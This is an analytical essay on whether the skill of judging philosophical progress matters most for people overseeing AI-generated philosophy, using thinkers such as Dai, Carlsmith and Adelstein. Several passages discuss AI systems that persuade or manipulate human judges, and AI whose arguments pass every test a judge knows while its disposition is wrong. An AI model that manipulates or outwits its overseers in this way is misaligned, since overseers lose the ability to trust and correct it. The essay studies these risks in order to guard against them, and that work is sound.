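# Metaphilosophical competence as the scarce skill for overseeing AI philosophy

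## What the claim says and what overseeing AI philosophy involves

Metaphilosophical competence is the ability to judge philosophical work, including whether an argument makes progress, whether a question is well formed, and how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The name comes from metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people do it. The term has circulated since at least 2018 among people who worry about advanced AI, many of them writing on the forum LessWrong rather than in philosophy journals. They care about this skill because AI systems now produce philosophical arguments, including some about ethics and the systems' own values, faster than anyone can assess them.

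An overseer here is a person who decides whether to accept, reject or revise such an argument, or to use it in training. Some writers think that very few people have metaphilosophical competence, and that an overseer needs it more than first-order ethical expertise, the obvious qualification for the job. First-order ethical expertise means knowledge of ethical questions themselves (what is right, good or fair) and skill in answering them.

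### Questions without an answer key

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) define the conceptual questions at issue here in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. These questions have no correct answer that anyone can realistically reach and no widely accepted method for resolving them, but people can still make progress on them by debating arguments. Ethics, free will and consciousness are the standard examples. Many subjects mix conceptual questions with other kinds. In voting theory, for example, what properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question, while whether a given list of properties is self-contradictory is ordinary mathematics.

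Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on cryptocurrency, similarly describes philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. Michael Dickens, in *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, describes it as what remains after every problem with a known formal method has split off into its own field, as physics and logic did. If these descriptions are right, philosophy is hard to check almost by definition.

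People can often assess a philosophical argument in its context even when they can't tell whether its conclusion is true. Cooper and colleagues imagine that Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob objects that the theory fails when amounts of well-being are infinite. Nobody knows whether utilitarianism is true, but anyone can see that Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.

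In mathematics, by contrast, a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof. Cooper and colleagues give the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a typical non-conceptual question because, however hard a proof is to find, a program can check it once somebody has written it in a formal language. Nobody knows what a program would need to check to answer "is utilitarianism true?" Dai calls philosophy "the opposite of math" because a proof can end a mathematical debate, give or take a round or two of corrections, while there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough to end every philosophical debate.

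Even in mathematics, people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended and decide whether the theorem was worth proving. Ethics also contains some proofs, and there the second task quickly becomes large. Dickens asked Anthropic's model Claude for three new impossibility theorems, each showing that some set of attractive principles cannot all hold together. All three proofs passed a quick sanity check. Dickens found the first somewhat interesting, though its result seemed obvious, and the other two uninteresting. The second depended entirely on one definition, and a principle that the theorem was supposed to be about made no difference. The third was a special case of a result that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Claude noticed both faults without prompting. A commenter was harsher about the first proof, pointing out that Claude had introduced an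 axiom that the proof never used. A proof checker would accept this, because an unused axiom does not make a proof invalid.

Much work outside mathematics is also hard to check, though it can usually be checked indirectly. Nobody can grade a forecast about 2040 today, but we can grade the same forecaster's predictions about last year and place some trust in the new forecast if those were right. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophy, and especially ethics, offers no feedback of this kind. Researchers can record how moral opinion shifts and where people come to agree, but this doesn't establish whether the agreement is correct.

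### Where human judgement enters

Since no program can do the checking, people do it, at several points in the making and use of an AI system.

Rating is the most direct form of oversight. People score a model's answers, or pick the better of two, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they preferred. If the raters prefer confident essays to careful ones, the model will learn to write confident essays. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog regards philosophy's lack of verifiable answers as the biggest part of the challenge, since it is unclear how AIs would come to know the right ones. He is still fairly hopeful that they could.

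Often a person writes a rubric, a list of grading criteria, and another AI uses it to grade more answers than any person could read. A mistake in the rubric affects every grade. A rubric is itself a piece of philosophy. For example, Cooper and colleagues graded critiques of philosophical positions with a rubric that gives separate scores for how central the disputed point is and how well the attack on it succeeds, which is already a view about what makes criticism good.

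Developers also write and approve documents that set out the values a model should have. *How political blinders hinder thought*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that OpenAI's specification mostly told the assistant what to do, while Anthropic tried to give Claude reasons for wanting to do it. Barak was unsure that the difference mattered much. Whoever approves a document that gives reasons is approving arguments, and the stakes may be high. In Robert Wiblin's February 2026 interview, the philosopher Will MacAskill ranks the character of AI models among the most important and most neglected influences on how the arrival of superintelligence goes.

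An overseer also has to decide whether to act on what an AI concludes. Carlsmith's examples include early choices about settling space and about global government after the arrival of very capable AI, where a wrong answer could become permanent. He also points out that people often get philosophical questions wrong without serious consequences. Whether a hot dog is a sandwich, for example, can stay unresolved. An overseer with limited time therefore has to work out which mistakes would do serious harm before checking which arguments are mistaken.

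### Four abilities

Metaphilosophical competence, as defined above, divides into four abilities, and a person might well have some of them without the others.

One part of overseeing AI philosophy is recognising progress, which can be an answer to a question, but also a refutation, a useful distinction, or a demonstration that the question was confused. An overseer who counts only answers will miss most of it. The impossibility theorems that Dickens had in mind are a good example. Such a theorem establishes that people must either give up one of its principles or accept a conclusion they dislike, but it does not establish which principle to give up. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* identifies the general difficulty as philosophy's lack of clear guidelines for telling whether an attempt has succeeded.

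Another is recognising confused questions, which have no answer as posed because they rest on a false presupposition, an ambiguity or a misuse of words. Carlsmith considers whether a self-replicating pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules, is alive. There may be no fact of the matter, because the ordinary concept of life wasn't developed to cover such cases. If so, an AI that argues for "yes" is mistaken to accept the question as posed, however brilliant its argument.

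An overseer must also estimate how hard a question is, because that determines how much one good argument should change anyone's mind. Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that may revise its output any number of times. It can eventually settle on the right answer, but a person watching it never knows whether the current output is final. Metaethics, which asks what moral claims are and whether any are objectively true, is an example of a hard subject. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* treats it as unsolved, which makes uncertainty the competent attitude. An AI that confidently announced a metaethical theory would therefore be giving evidence of poor judgement, even if the theory later turned out to be true.

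Finally, overseers need to resist arguments that persuade without being good, whether through fluency, flattery or length. Dickens worries that training AI to be better at philosophy would also make it better at talking people into false positions. Carlsmith describes a subtler version, in which an AI can predict that a person will give opposite answers depending on how it frames the question. The person's answer is then weak evidence of which answer is right. Carlsmith still counts the best human evaluators among the available tools, but Dai, in a reply, doubts that human evaluation stays safe once a superhuman system is optimising against it.

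### Four claims

To call metaphilosophical competence the scarce skill for overseeing AI philosophy is to make four claims at once:

1. The competence exists. Some people really do judge philosophical work better than others, and do so reliably.
2. People can have it without first-order ethical expertise, and the reverse.
3. For an overseer, it matters more than ethical expertise does.
4. It is scarce.

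These can fail separately, and the practical advice depends on which one does. If the first fails, there is no competence to look for. A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) takes seriously the possibility that there is no right way to do philosophy, any more than there are right preferences, and that people make it up from their background and surroundings. Carlsmith leaves room for something similar, at least in ethics, and suggests that "good" philosophy might mean the kind humans would endorse on reflection. A version of the competence would then still exist, but it would be more parochial, and different people might endorse different things.

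If the first claim holds and the second fails, AI companies should hire ethicists. The third claim depends on what AI systems get wrong. If they know the ethical literature better than any overseer and go wrong mainly in how much weight they put on their own conclusions, the overseer has to supply judgement about progress. The overseer needs expertise in ethics instead if the systems make errors within ethics that only a specialist would spot. Dai worries that AI's philosophical competence will lag behind its technical skill, a main topic of Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*.

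Existing estimates of how many people have enough metaphilosophical competence are guesses. In the discussion of *Metaphilosophical competence can't be disentangled from alignment*, LessWrong user zhukeepa (2018) put the number at under 100, and possibly zero. Another participant thought it must be above 1% of humanity, or around 80 million people. The two estimates differ by a factor of several hundred thousand. Both are estimates of how many people could be made a quadrillion times more powerful and still probably avoid an irreversible catastrophe. That is a much more demanding test than an AI company needs for its overseers, since someone could fail it and still be good at marking philosophy essays.

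### An example: the mere addition paradox

The British philosopher Derek Parfit set out the mere addition paradox in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It concerns how to compare populations of different sizes. Take three of them, with well-being on a scale where anything above zero is a life worth living:

| Population | Who is in it | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
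| A+ | the same 1 million at 100, plus 1 million others at 40 | 140 million | 70 |
| B | 2 million people at 80 | 160 million | 80 |

A+ seems no worse than A, because it only adds people who are glad to be alive and who harm nobody. B seems better than A+, since it has higher total wellbeing, higher average wellbeing and perfect equality. Yet many people judge A better than B. Suppose that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. A must then be better than A+, which contradicts the first judgement. If people instead give up the preference for A over B, repeating the steps leads them towards preferring a vast population of lives barely worth living, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

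An AI system might produce a fluent ten-page essay claiming to have solved the paradox. Its solution is that "better than" is not transitive, so all three judgements can be true.

An ethicist would check the essay against what the field knows:

- Is A+ really no worse than A? Some philosophers deny it, for instance because A+ contains an inequality that A lacks. The essay should say why that reply fails.
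- What happens if the original million people gain slightly in the move to A+? Then A+ looks better than A, B better than A+, and A better than B. Every option is worse than some other option, and the essay owes an account of which one to choose.
- Has anyone proposed this before? The philosopher Larry Temkin connected the paradox with intransitivity in 1987.
- Does giving up transitivity get rid of the wider problem? Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems about populations, and a commenter on Dickens's post notes that the later ones do not need transitivity.

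Someone judging progress would ask other things, and could ask most of them about a paradox in any branch of philosophy:

- Why drop transitivity in particular? The three judgements and transitivity cannot all be true, so rejecting any one of the four restores consistency. Without an independent reason for rejecting this one, the essay has restated the paradox.
- Would the same move dissolve every puzzle built from a chain of comparisons, including chains that are obviously fine?
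- Does "better than" mean the same thing throughout? A reader may be comparing A with B by how well each person lives, and B with A+ by how equal people are. In that case the trouble is an ambiguity, and the example is no evidence against transitivity.
- Specialists have argued about this for four decades. How likely is it that ten pages finished the job?
- If the same system wrote an equally polished defence of transitivity, would that be just as convincing? If so, the reader's sense of conviction is worth very little.

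A sensible overseer would probably delete "solved" and keep any new reason the essay gives for doubting transitivity. But to tell whether a reason is new, the overseer has to know about Temkin, and that knowledge is on the ethicist's list. So the second claim, that the two kinds of skill are separable, is less obvious than the two lists make it look.

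## The argument that judging progress is the scarce skill

No single writer gives the whole argument for putting metaphilosophical competence first. Dai, Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog each supply part of it, and they disagree about other parts. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Philosophy not only lacks an established method but is also so slow that a lifetime of work on a hard question rarely justifies much confidence in the answer. Dai makes this claim in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*.
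2. Advanced AI systems will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them, and some wrong answers could do permanent damage. This comes from Carlsmith.
3. An AI that can do good philosophy won't necessarily do it. Developers have to draw it out, and for that they need some way to tell good philosophy from bad. Carlsmith holds this too.
4. Human judgement has to come first in telling them apart. Bentham's Bulldog builds a plan on this, while Dai doubts that human judgement is up to it.
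5. The judges should mark how well an AI reasons, whether or not they agree with its conclusions. This is a rule of Bentham's Bulldog's plan.
6. Few people can do this well. The boldest version comes from zhukeepa.

The conclusion is that an AI company choosing overseers should look first for people who can judge progress, and only then for people who know ethics. None of the three writers draws this conclusion in their essays. It also depends on the assumption that someone can judge ethical reasoning well without knowing much ethics.

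The claim that few people can do this has the least support. Dai has long complained that hardly anyone works on metaphilosophy, but that doesn't mean few people could. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought the concept so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up doing it. If that is right, plenty of people may have the skill without calling it metaphilosophy. Dai has also imagined a saner civilisation in which large numbers of philosophy professors work with AI researchers. In that picture, the field lacks attention rather than talent, and a lack of attention is easier to fix.

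### Why people could fix AI-drawn hands

Dai's best-known illustration comes from image generators, which in January 2024 could produce beautiful landscapes but also produced hands with six fingers or two thumbs. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) lists the likely causes: hands take many poses, other objects often hide part of them, and they are small and blurry in most training images. The available fixes were crude. One was to redraw the hands with a second program, with little regard for what they were holding. Another was to add "hands" to the list of things for the generator to avoid, which oddly produced better hands as well as fewer of them.

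Dai still expected the problem to go away. Anyone can spot a bad hand in a second, so developers get fast feedback. People also understand the anatomy of hands explicitly and can build that knowledge into software. If the training images aren't good enough, someone can photograph more hands.

Philosophy has the same problems, since good examples are scarce and a lot of poor material is labeled "philosophy". But Dai thinks the remedies that work for hands aren't available, because nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy or write down the principles behind it, and it is hard to tell whether an AI is getting better at it. Dai noted in a later comment that AI-generated hands did improve a great deal. This supports the comparison's optimism about hands but is little evidence about philosophy.

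One commenter suspected that the landscapes were just as bad as the hands, but that viewers didn't notice. Dai doubted this, because no human artist who could paint those landscapes would get the number of fingers wrong. Another commenter pointed out that AI-generated faces usually looked fine, even though people pay close attention to faces. So the suggestion probably doesn't explain why the hands looked worse, but it is still a useful warning about philosophy. Some mistakes in an AI's essay are like a sixth finger, such as a quotation from a book that doesn't exist. Most readers will miss others, which are more like a tree whose branches couldn't grow that way.

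Another commenter distinguished two possible meanings of "no good training data". It could mean that good philosophy exists and some people can recognize it, but collecting it is laborious, or that nobody can tell good philosophy from bad well enough to collect it. Dai gave some credence to each. The argument for hiring skilled judges works only if the first is true, because under the second there are none to hire.

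Bad hands in AI-generated images also had the advantage that everyone complained about them. In a 2026 interview with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, Dai discussed "illegible problems", very important problems that almost nobody has noticed. Flawed AI philosophy could easily be one. When Dai wrote the post about hands, more people were visibly working on how AI draws hands than on its philosophical reasoning.

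### Why a store of good ratings may not be enough

An AI company might hope to pay excellent philosophers just once, to rate several thousand arguments. It would then train a model to imitate their ratings and search for arguments that the model scores highly. Dai considered a plan of this kind in 2019 and gave a reason to distrust it.

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities. People propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and they change how they do both as they learn. The plan copies only the evaluating. Dai thinks the other two are very hard for a model to learn, because there are few good examples of proposing and the changes happen inside people's heads, where nobody can record them. He allows that the plan might work anyway, but sees no reason to be confident that it will, especially over long periods.

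Suppose a philosopher needs three readings to notice that an argument relies on two different meanings of "better". She will look for the same trick in the next paper, but a model trained on her ratings from the month before won't reflect what she learned. If Dai is right, companies need to retain good judges, and old ratings become outdated as the arguments change.

A commenter on the 2019 post was more hopeful, suggesting that researchers could build successively better models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with human reasoning held out of the training data. If the models kept agreeing with each other and with people, that would be a reason to trust them. Dai replied that every model might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test for because nobody yet knows they exist.

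### Capability and disposition

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, is less worried than Dai about whether AI will be able to do philosophy. He wants AI to do "human-like philosophy", his name for the kind people would endorse on reflection.

Carlsmith separates the capability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects the capability to arrive eventually without special effort, since an AI that is better than people at everything is also better at this. A superintelligence facing a hard choice about manipulation would know how people would extend their ethics to cover the case, but it might still act differently. He adds that timing matters, because researchers will want help from weaker systems first, and those may need deliberate training in philosophy.

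He gives a tentative reason why the disposition could be hard to instil. When a subject has an objectively good method, training in neighbouring subjects may push an AI towards that method. Different alien species would probably settle on similar ways of checking whether a new technology is safe, but they might not settle on similar ethics. If human moral reasoning is partly an accident of human psychology, teaching it is more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them physics.

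If an AI is bad at philosophy, a good judge who reads its arguments has a chance of catching the flaws, but an AI that is good at philosophy and has the wrong disposition could write arguments that pass every test the judge knows. Besides human evaluation, Carlsmith's remedies include tools for examining a model's reasoning from the inside and experiments that let AI systems reflect on their values in a contained setting to see where they end up. Both the tools and the experiments need machine-learning researchers. So the more Carlsmith is right about disposition, the less plausible it is that judging arguments is *the* scarce skill.

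He also rejects several popular versions of the idea that AI alignment depends on philosophy:

- **An AI's values must be exactly right, because it will run everything.** Carlsmith would rather build systems that follow instructions and don't need that much trust.
- **Every concept in an AI's goals must survive unlimited optimisation.** The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people couldn't even build a machine that maximises paperclips, because it would drift towards odd objects that it counts as paperclips and we don't. Carlsmith answers that a concept only has to survive the pressure that a particular AI actually puts on it. An AI can be honest without trying to be as honest as possible.
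- **People must settle questions such as consciousness and metaethics beforehand, or at least find a procedure that is sure to settle them.** Carlsmith thinks it is enough to take the next few steps well, as people have always had to.

It also doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives, so most of the delicate questions can wait until safe AI systems can help with them. Manipulation is his main exception, because people have only a rough idea of where persuasion turns into manipulation, and an AI helping with safety research is already in a position to manipulate the researchers.

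On this view, companies need excellent philosophical judges for only a fairly short list of topics, so the skill is less scarce in practice even if no more people have it.

Dai replied that Carlsmith had underplayed the difficulties. He fears that AI's philosophy will lag behind its other abilities. It may still look competent, and by the time AI systems beat people at most other things, it might be too late to stop. He also pointed out that much of human philosophy has to be wrong, given how much philosophers disagree, so it isn't clear what an AI should imitate. Developers could impose their own tradition on everyone or try to reproduce the whole range of traditions, but Dai finds neither acceptable.

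Dai later added one narrow way out, in which the AI systems realise that they are bad at philosophy and see what follows from that. They would need some metaphilosophical competence of their own to do this. He expects them to lack that competence by default too, though he thinks the lack may be somewhat easier to fix than bad philosophy.

### A ladder of graders

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, has the most concrete plan for turning human judgement into something better. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers would use the grades to improve them. In time this should produce systems somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on, in what Adelstein calls an escalating ladder. He puts today's models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students, so on his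 estimate humans still need to do the early grading.

The ladder depends on the assumption that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Adelstein's example is that recognising that Derek Parfit's philosophy is very good is easier than doing philosophy at his level. Carlsmith makes a similar assumption when he recommends using the best human evaluators. A commenter on Adelstein's post at Forethought asked why anyone should believe this assumption, since it was "not at all obvious".

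Parfit is a poor test case because he is famous. Anyone who opens *Reasons and Persons* today knows that other philosophers have spent forty years on it, and may be recognising its reputation rather than judging its quality. A fairer test would remove the author's name and put an unfamiliar chapter that has substance next to an equally polished one that has none.

In other subjects, people recognise superior skill only by its results. A weak chess player can't see why a grandmaster's quiet move is strong but can see who wins. Philosophy has no such clear result to show a less skilled person who is better at it.

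The gap looks most believable for objections. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier attacked the theory that knowledge is justified true belief by describing people whose justified beliefs were true only by luck. Thinking of these cases took originality, but a student can see the problem in about five minutes. Yet philosophers who accepted the theory before 1963 had looked at it and seen nothing wrong. Recognising a flaw that someone points out is much easier than confirming that an argument has no flaws, and an overseer who accepts an AI's argument is doing something closer to confirming.

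At higher levels of oversight, AI systems do the grading, and there is some evidence that AI can learn to produce good work before it can reliably recognize it. Dai reported that AI-drawn hands had improved, but when he showed several leading models of early 2025 a picture containing eight fingers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted ten, and ChatGPT 4o counted twelve. Image generators had learned to draw hands before these models could reliably check them. Counting fingers is very different from judging philosophy, and the models have since been replaced, but the example shows that recognition doesn't always come first.

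Even a real gap might not be wide enough, because errors compound. If each generation of graders keeps 95% of the right standards it inherits and loses the rest for good, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) survive after ten generations. If each generation keeps 90%, only about 35% survive. For 90% to survive, each generation has to keep about 99%.

This arithmetic holds only if no generation recovers what an earlier one lost. Adelstein could reasonably object that better philosophers notice their teachers' mistakes, and sometimes they do. But a grader needs a standard to recognise a mistake, and if that standard has also been lost, the mistake stays. In an interview for Forethought, Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires.

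As a partial safeguard, Adelstein suggests that developers could train several separate lines of AI philosophers and trust them only where they agree. This would catch mistakes peculiar to one line, but not mistakes that all the lines inherited from the same human graders or books.

His rule about marking reasoning rather than conclusions is also harder to follow than it sounds. He allows graders to treat a wildly wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, as a sign that the reasoning went wrong somewhere. In ethics, graders can't always tell a wildly wrong conclusion from an unfamiliar one. The same interview discussed the worry that people will select against moral reasoning whose results look weird to them, and so make something mediocre permanent.

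Adelstein grants that the gap might close at higher levels, and that a perfect Kantian might be no better or worse a philosopher than a perfect utilitarian, in which case the plan could lead to several different moral views. He gives about 60% odds that the world could, in principle, build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. He also thinks another plan, Carl Shulman's, may be the most promising, since it starts from questions whose answers people can check. When he suggested in the comments that the AI systems should also get the right answers in philosophical cases where people feel sure, a reader asked what method would decide which answers count as right. Someone still has to decide that, and doing so takes the same competence that the plan is supposed to build.

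### How much a better judge is worth

A simple calculation helps show when it is worth improving the judge and when it is worth improving the AI. Suppose an AI system offers 1,000 arguments, of which 100 are sound, meaning here that they deserve acceptance. A judge who accepts 80% of the sound arguments and 30% of the unsound ones will accept 80 sound arguments and 270 unsound ones. The judge is right about most of the 1,000 arguments, but only 23% of the accepted ones are sound because so many of the original arguments were unsound.

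| What changes | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | Sound share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| The judge accepts every sound argument | 100 | 270 | 27% |
| The judge accepts 15% of unsound arguments | 80 | 135 | 37% |
| The AI offers 200 sound arguments in 1,000 | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| The judge accepts 10% of unsound arguments | 80 | 90 | 47% |

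This judge benefits a lot from learning to reject bad arguments, but barely from learning to recognize good ones. Cutting the share of bad arguments it accepts from 30% to 10% helps more than doubling how often the AI's arguments are sound.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds. If *p* is the share of offered arguments that are sound, *t* the judge's acceptance rate for sound arguments and *f* the rate for unsound ones, then the odds that an accepted argument is sound are

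*p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*.

Cutting *f* from 30% to 10% multiplies the odds by 3, whatever the value of *p*. Doubling *p* multiplies them by 2(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*), which is 2.25 when *p* is 10% and grows as *p* rises. The two changes have the same effect when *p* is 25%. Above that, doubling the share of the AI's arguments that are sound raises the odds more than the better judge does.

The comparison also reverses if the judge improves less. Starting from 10% sound, false acceptance has to fall below about 13% for the better judge to beat the better AI. Halving it to 15% isn't enough, and doubling the sound share beats halving false acceptance from any starting point. The judge comes out ahead partly because its improvement is threefold and the AI's is twofold. The figures can't establish that judgement is worth more in general, because that depends on which improvement is easier to get.

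Whether the better AI or the better judge is preferable also depends on how much harm mistakes do. The better AI leaves its overseer with 160 sound arguments and 240 unsound ones, while the better judge ends up with 80 sound and 90 unsound. The better AI is far more useful to someone collecting ideas to think about. But the better judge comes out ahead if accepting an unsound argument does more than about half as much harm as accepting a sound one does good, which is surely the case when a decision can't be reversed.

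Better AI may also make the judge less reliable. Suppose that training doubles the share of sound arguments to 20% but makes the unsound ones so persuasive that the judge accepts 60% of them. The sound share of accepted arguments is then 25%, so the added persuasiveness cancels nearly all the benefit of doubling the share of sound arguments. Dai lists AI systems optimised for persuasion among his main worries.

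However, a company may not need an exceptional judge. It could use two ordinary judges with the original error rates and accept only the arguments that both accept. If their mistakes are independent, they pass 64 sound arguments and 81 unsound ones, so 44% of the accepted arguments are sound, close to what the excellent judge achieves alone. But if both judges fall for the same fluent prose, the second adds nothing. Much of the case for rare talent therefore depends on ordinary judges making the same mistakes.

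### Is philosophy a special case?

One commenter on the hands comparison asked why AI wouldn't learn philosophy from the existing literature and human ratings, as it learns other things. The commenter argued that if it didn't, people would surely notice, and they wouldn't hand power to systems they knew were bad at philosophy, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at maths.

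The commenter acknowledged that this fails if people can't tell good philosophy from bad, but argued that philosophy is then just one instance of a general problem. An AI that learns from human approval has an incentive to produce whatever looks good, in economic policy as much as in ethics. The commenter therefore thought researchers would do better to work on training that rewards real quality in every subject.

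Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, while some philosophical mistakes may be permanent. For example, technology might one day let people lock in their current values, and many might do so to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology. He said he was unsure about much of this but thought the uncertainty itself meant there could be a lot of risk.

This is a good reason to take care over philosophy, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because it shows that the stakes are higher, while the commenter's point was about method. Someone good at seeing through attractive but bad economic proposals might be just as good at seeing through attractive but bad ethics. Dai comes closer to an answer in his 2026 reply to Carlsmith, where he says that scalable oversight (using AI help to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) seems to face unique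 difficulties in philosophy. He doesn't say what they are, but the main one is presumably the lack of a trustworthy standard to check against.

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson would probably side with the commenter. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes his view that philosophy is a science much like others, although, like mathematics and computer science, it isn't a natural science. If Williamson is right, a company could look for overseers among the many thousands of people who are good at judging theoretical work in any field.

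## Whether judging progress can be separated from ethical expertise

Hiring judges of progress ahead of ethicists makes sense only if a person can have one skill without the other. Philosophers have long argued about the closely related question of whether studying moral arguments makes anyone better at ethics.

In 1949 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer gave an extreme answer. He held that moral judgements express attitudes and can't be true or false, and that moral philosophers only analyse what people are doing when they make such judgements. On this view, people who look to a moral philosopher for guidance are making a mistake. C. D. Broad, another British philosopher, compared ethical theory to the mathematics of a golf ball's flight, which doesn't help anyone play better golf.

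The philosopher Peter Singer disagreed in *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that working out what to do takes information, skill in combining it with a moral view, and some suspicion of one's own motives, since a person who likes meat may be biased about whether eating it is wrong. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well, and has time to think, should therefore reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. Jakob Lohmar has since defended the same position.

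If Singer is right that practice with moral arguments produces both skills, people who have one should usually have the other. Broad's view implies that someone could easily have one without the other, so there should be excellent critics of ethical theories whose own moral advice is no better than anyone else's.

### Grading without agreeing

Ordinary academic practice supports separating the judgment of progress from ethical expertise. In a later lecture, *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) points out that teachers grade essays on the quality of the argument rather than on whether they agree with the conclusion. He also repeats a story from the psychologist Joshua Greene, whose ethics professor at Harvard assigned Singer's essay on what rich people owe the poor. The professor told the class, in effect, that the essay clearly couldn't be right but that it would be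 interesting to find the mistake. The professor evidently thought the argument was good enough to teach even though the conclusion was false. However, this is how academics think they should grade, which is only weak evidence that they do.

People on opposite sides of a debate also tend to agree about which objections are serious. Many utilitarians, including some who end up accepting the repugnant conclusion, treat it as a real problem for their theory.

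A reader can also often spot an irrelevant reply without taking sides. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody can step completely outside their own life and evaluate it from there. Singer answers that some effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can, come close to being living refutations of this. One of them, Ian Ross, earned $400,000 in 2014 and gave away 95% of it. A reader who hasn't decided whether Williams was right can still notice that Ross may have given the money because helping strangers is central to who he is, in which case he hasn't stepped outside his own life.

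"Moral expertise" may also be too broad a term. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, describes the philosopher Julia Driver's distinction between people who judge moral cases well, people who behave well and people who understand the nature of morality. Similarly, a fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet are all experts in language but may lack each other's skills. Jones and Schroeter (2012), in *Moral expertise*, likewise argue that moral expertise typically has several strands, each limited to a particular domain.

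Alvin Goldman's distinction in *Experts* (2001) between a field's primary and secondary questions fits overseers better. The primary questions are the ones its researchers most want to answer, such as whether euthanasia is ever right. The secondary questions are about what evidence and arguments bear on the primary ones, and how leading researchers assess them. Goldman is willing to call someone an expert in a weak sense if they know the secondary questions thoroughly, even if they are wrong about most of the primary ones.

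Goldman's weak expert shows that judging ethical arguments well is different from being right about ethics, but a weak expert has still read a great deal of ethics. A company that wants to hire clever people who have never studied ethics is relying on the much stronger claim that people can judge ethical arguments well without knowing the subject. Essay grading and refereeing don't support that claim, because graders and referees know the subject.

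### Where ethics gets into the grade

Many premises in ethics rest on moral intuitions, which are judgements about cases that seem right without argument. To decide whether such a premise is true, a grader has to answer an ethical question.

Cholbi makes this point against the philosopher Dien Ho. Ho had noted that physicists remain experts even though quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, so there may be moral experts who don't know which moral theory is correct. Cholbi replies that the comparison works only where physicists agree about the observations. People go to moral experts when the moral equivalent of observations is in dispute, such as whether a doctor may help a dying patient end her life. A moral theory also has to explain why an act is right, while a scientific theory may only need to make accurate predictions. Cholbi concludes that a moral expert must know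 the correct moral theory, or the best one.

That is too much to ask of most overseers. Cholbi is describing a person whose moral advice others should trust, and an overseer who returns an essay because a step is missing isn't giving moral advice. The objection does have force when an overseer approves a conclusion so that developers can act on it, because that is very like giving moral advice. Keith Dowding might disagree even in that case, since he argues that society should accept advice on moral issues from some bodies without supposing that their members know more about what is moral.

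A theory can also change the standards by which people judge it. Cholbi's example is Jonathan Dancy's particularism, which denies that there are defensible moral principles. It holds that a consideration can count against an act in one case and in favour of it in another. Ethicists usually test a claim by generalising it and looking for counterexamples, but a particularist can reply that the counterexample is a different case. A grader who marks an essay down for offering no general principle is therefore assuming that particularism is false.

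The same thing happens outside ethics. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is almost never wrong has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* complained about someone who admitted that people who take only the closed box end up richer on average, yet still argued for taking both. Another commenter replied that this fact is practically part of the problem, so anyone who favours two boxes has already taken it into account. The two camps disagree about whether ending up richer shows that a choice was rational, so a grader who treats it as decisive is taking a side.

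Adelstein acknowledged that the perfect Kantian and the perfect utilitarian pose a difficulty for his ladder. Suppose neither makes logical mistakes and both can answer every objection in the literature. One starts from the belief that it is always wrong to treat a person merely as a means, and the other from the belief that only well-being matters. They might argue forever without agreeing. Both sides of the dispute about separation can use this example. The two reason equally well but can't both be right, so good reasoning and correct ethics must be different things. But a grader who looks only at reasoning will give both of them full marks and won't be able to say whose advice to follow.

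### One argument graded twice

Singer's best-known argument is short enough to grade in full. A version of it follows, with separate grades for its structure and its premises.

| Step | Structure | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes. | Clear and needed | Nearly everyone accepts it |
| 2. For a comparable cost, a donor can save the life of a child in a poor country. | Needed, but "comparable" calls for a figure | A factual question about what charities achieve |
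| 3. There is no morally important difference between the two cases. | Carries most of the weight, so needs the longest defence | An ethical question, and a disputed one |
| 4. So it is seriously wrong not to donate. | Follows from 1 to 3 | True if 1 to 3 are true |

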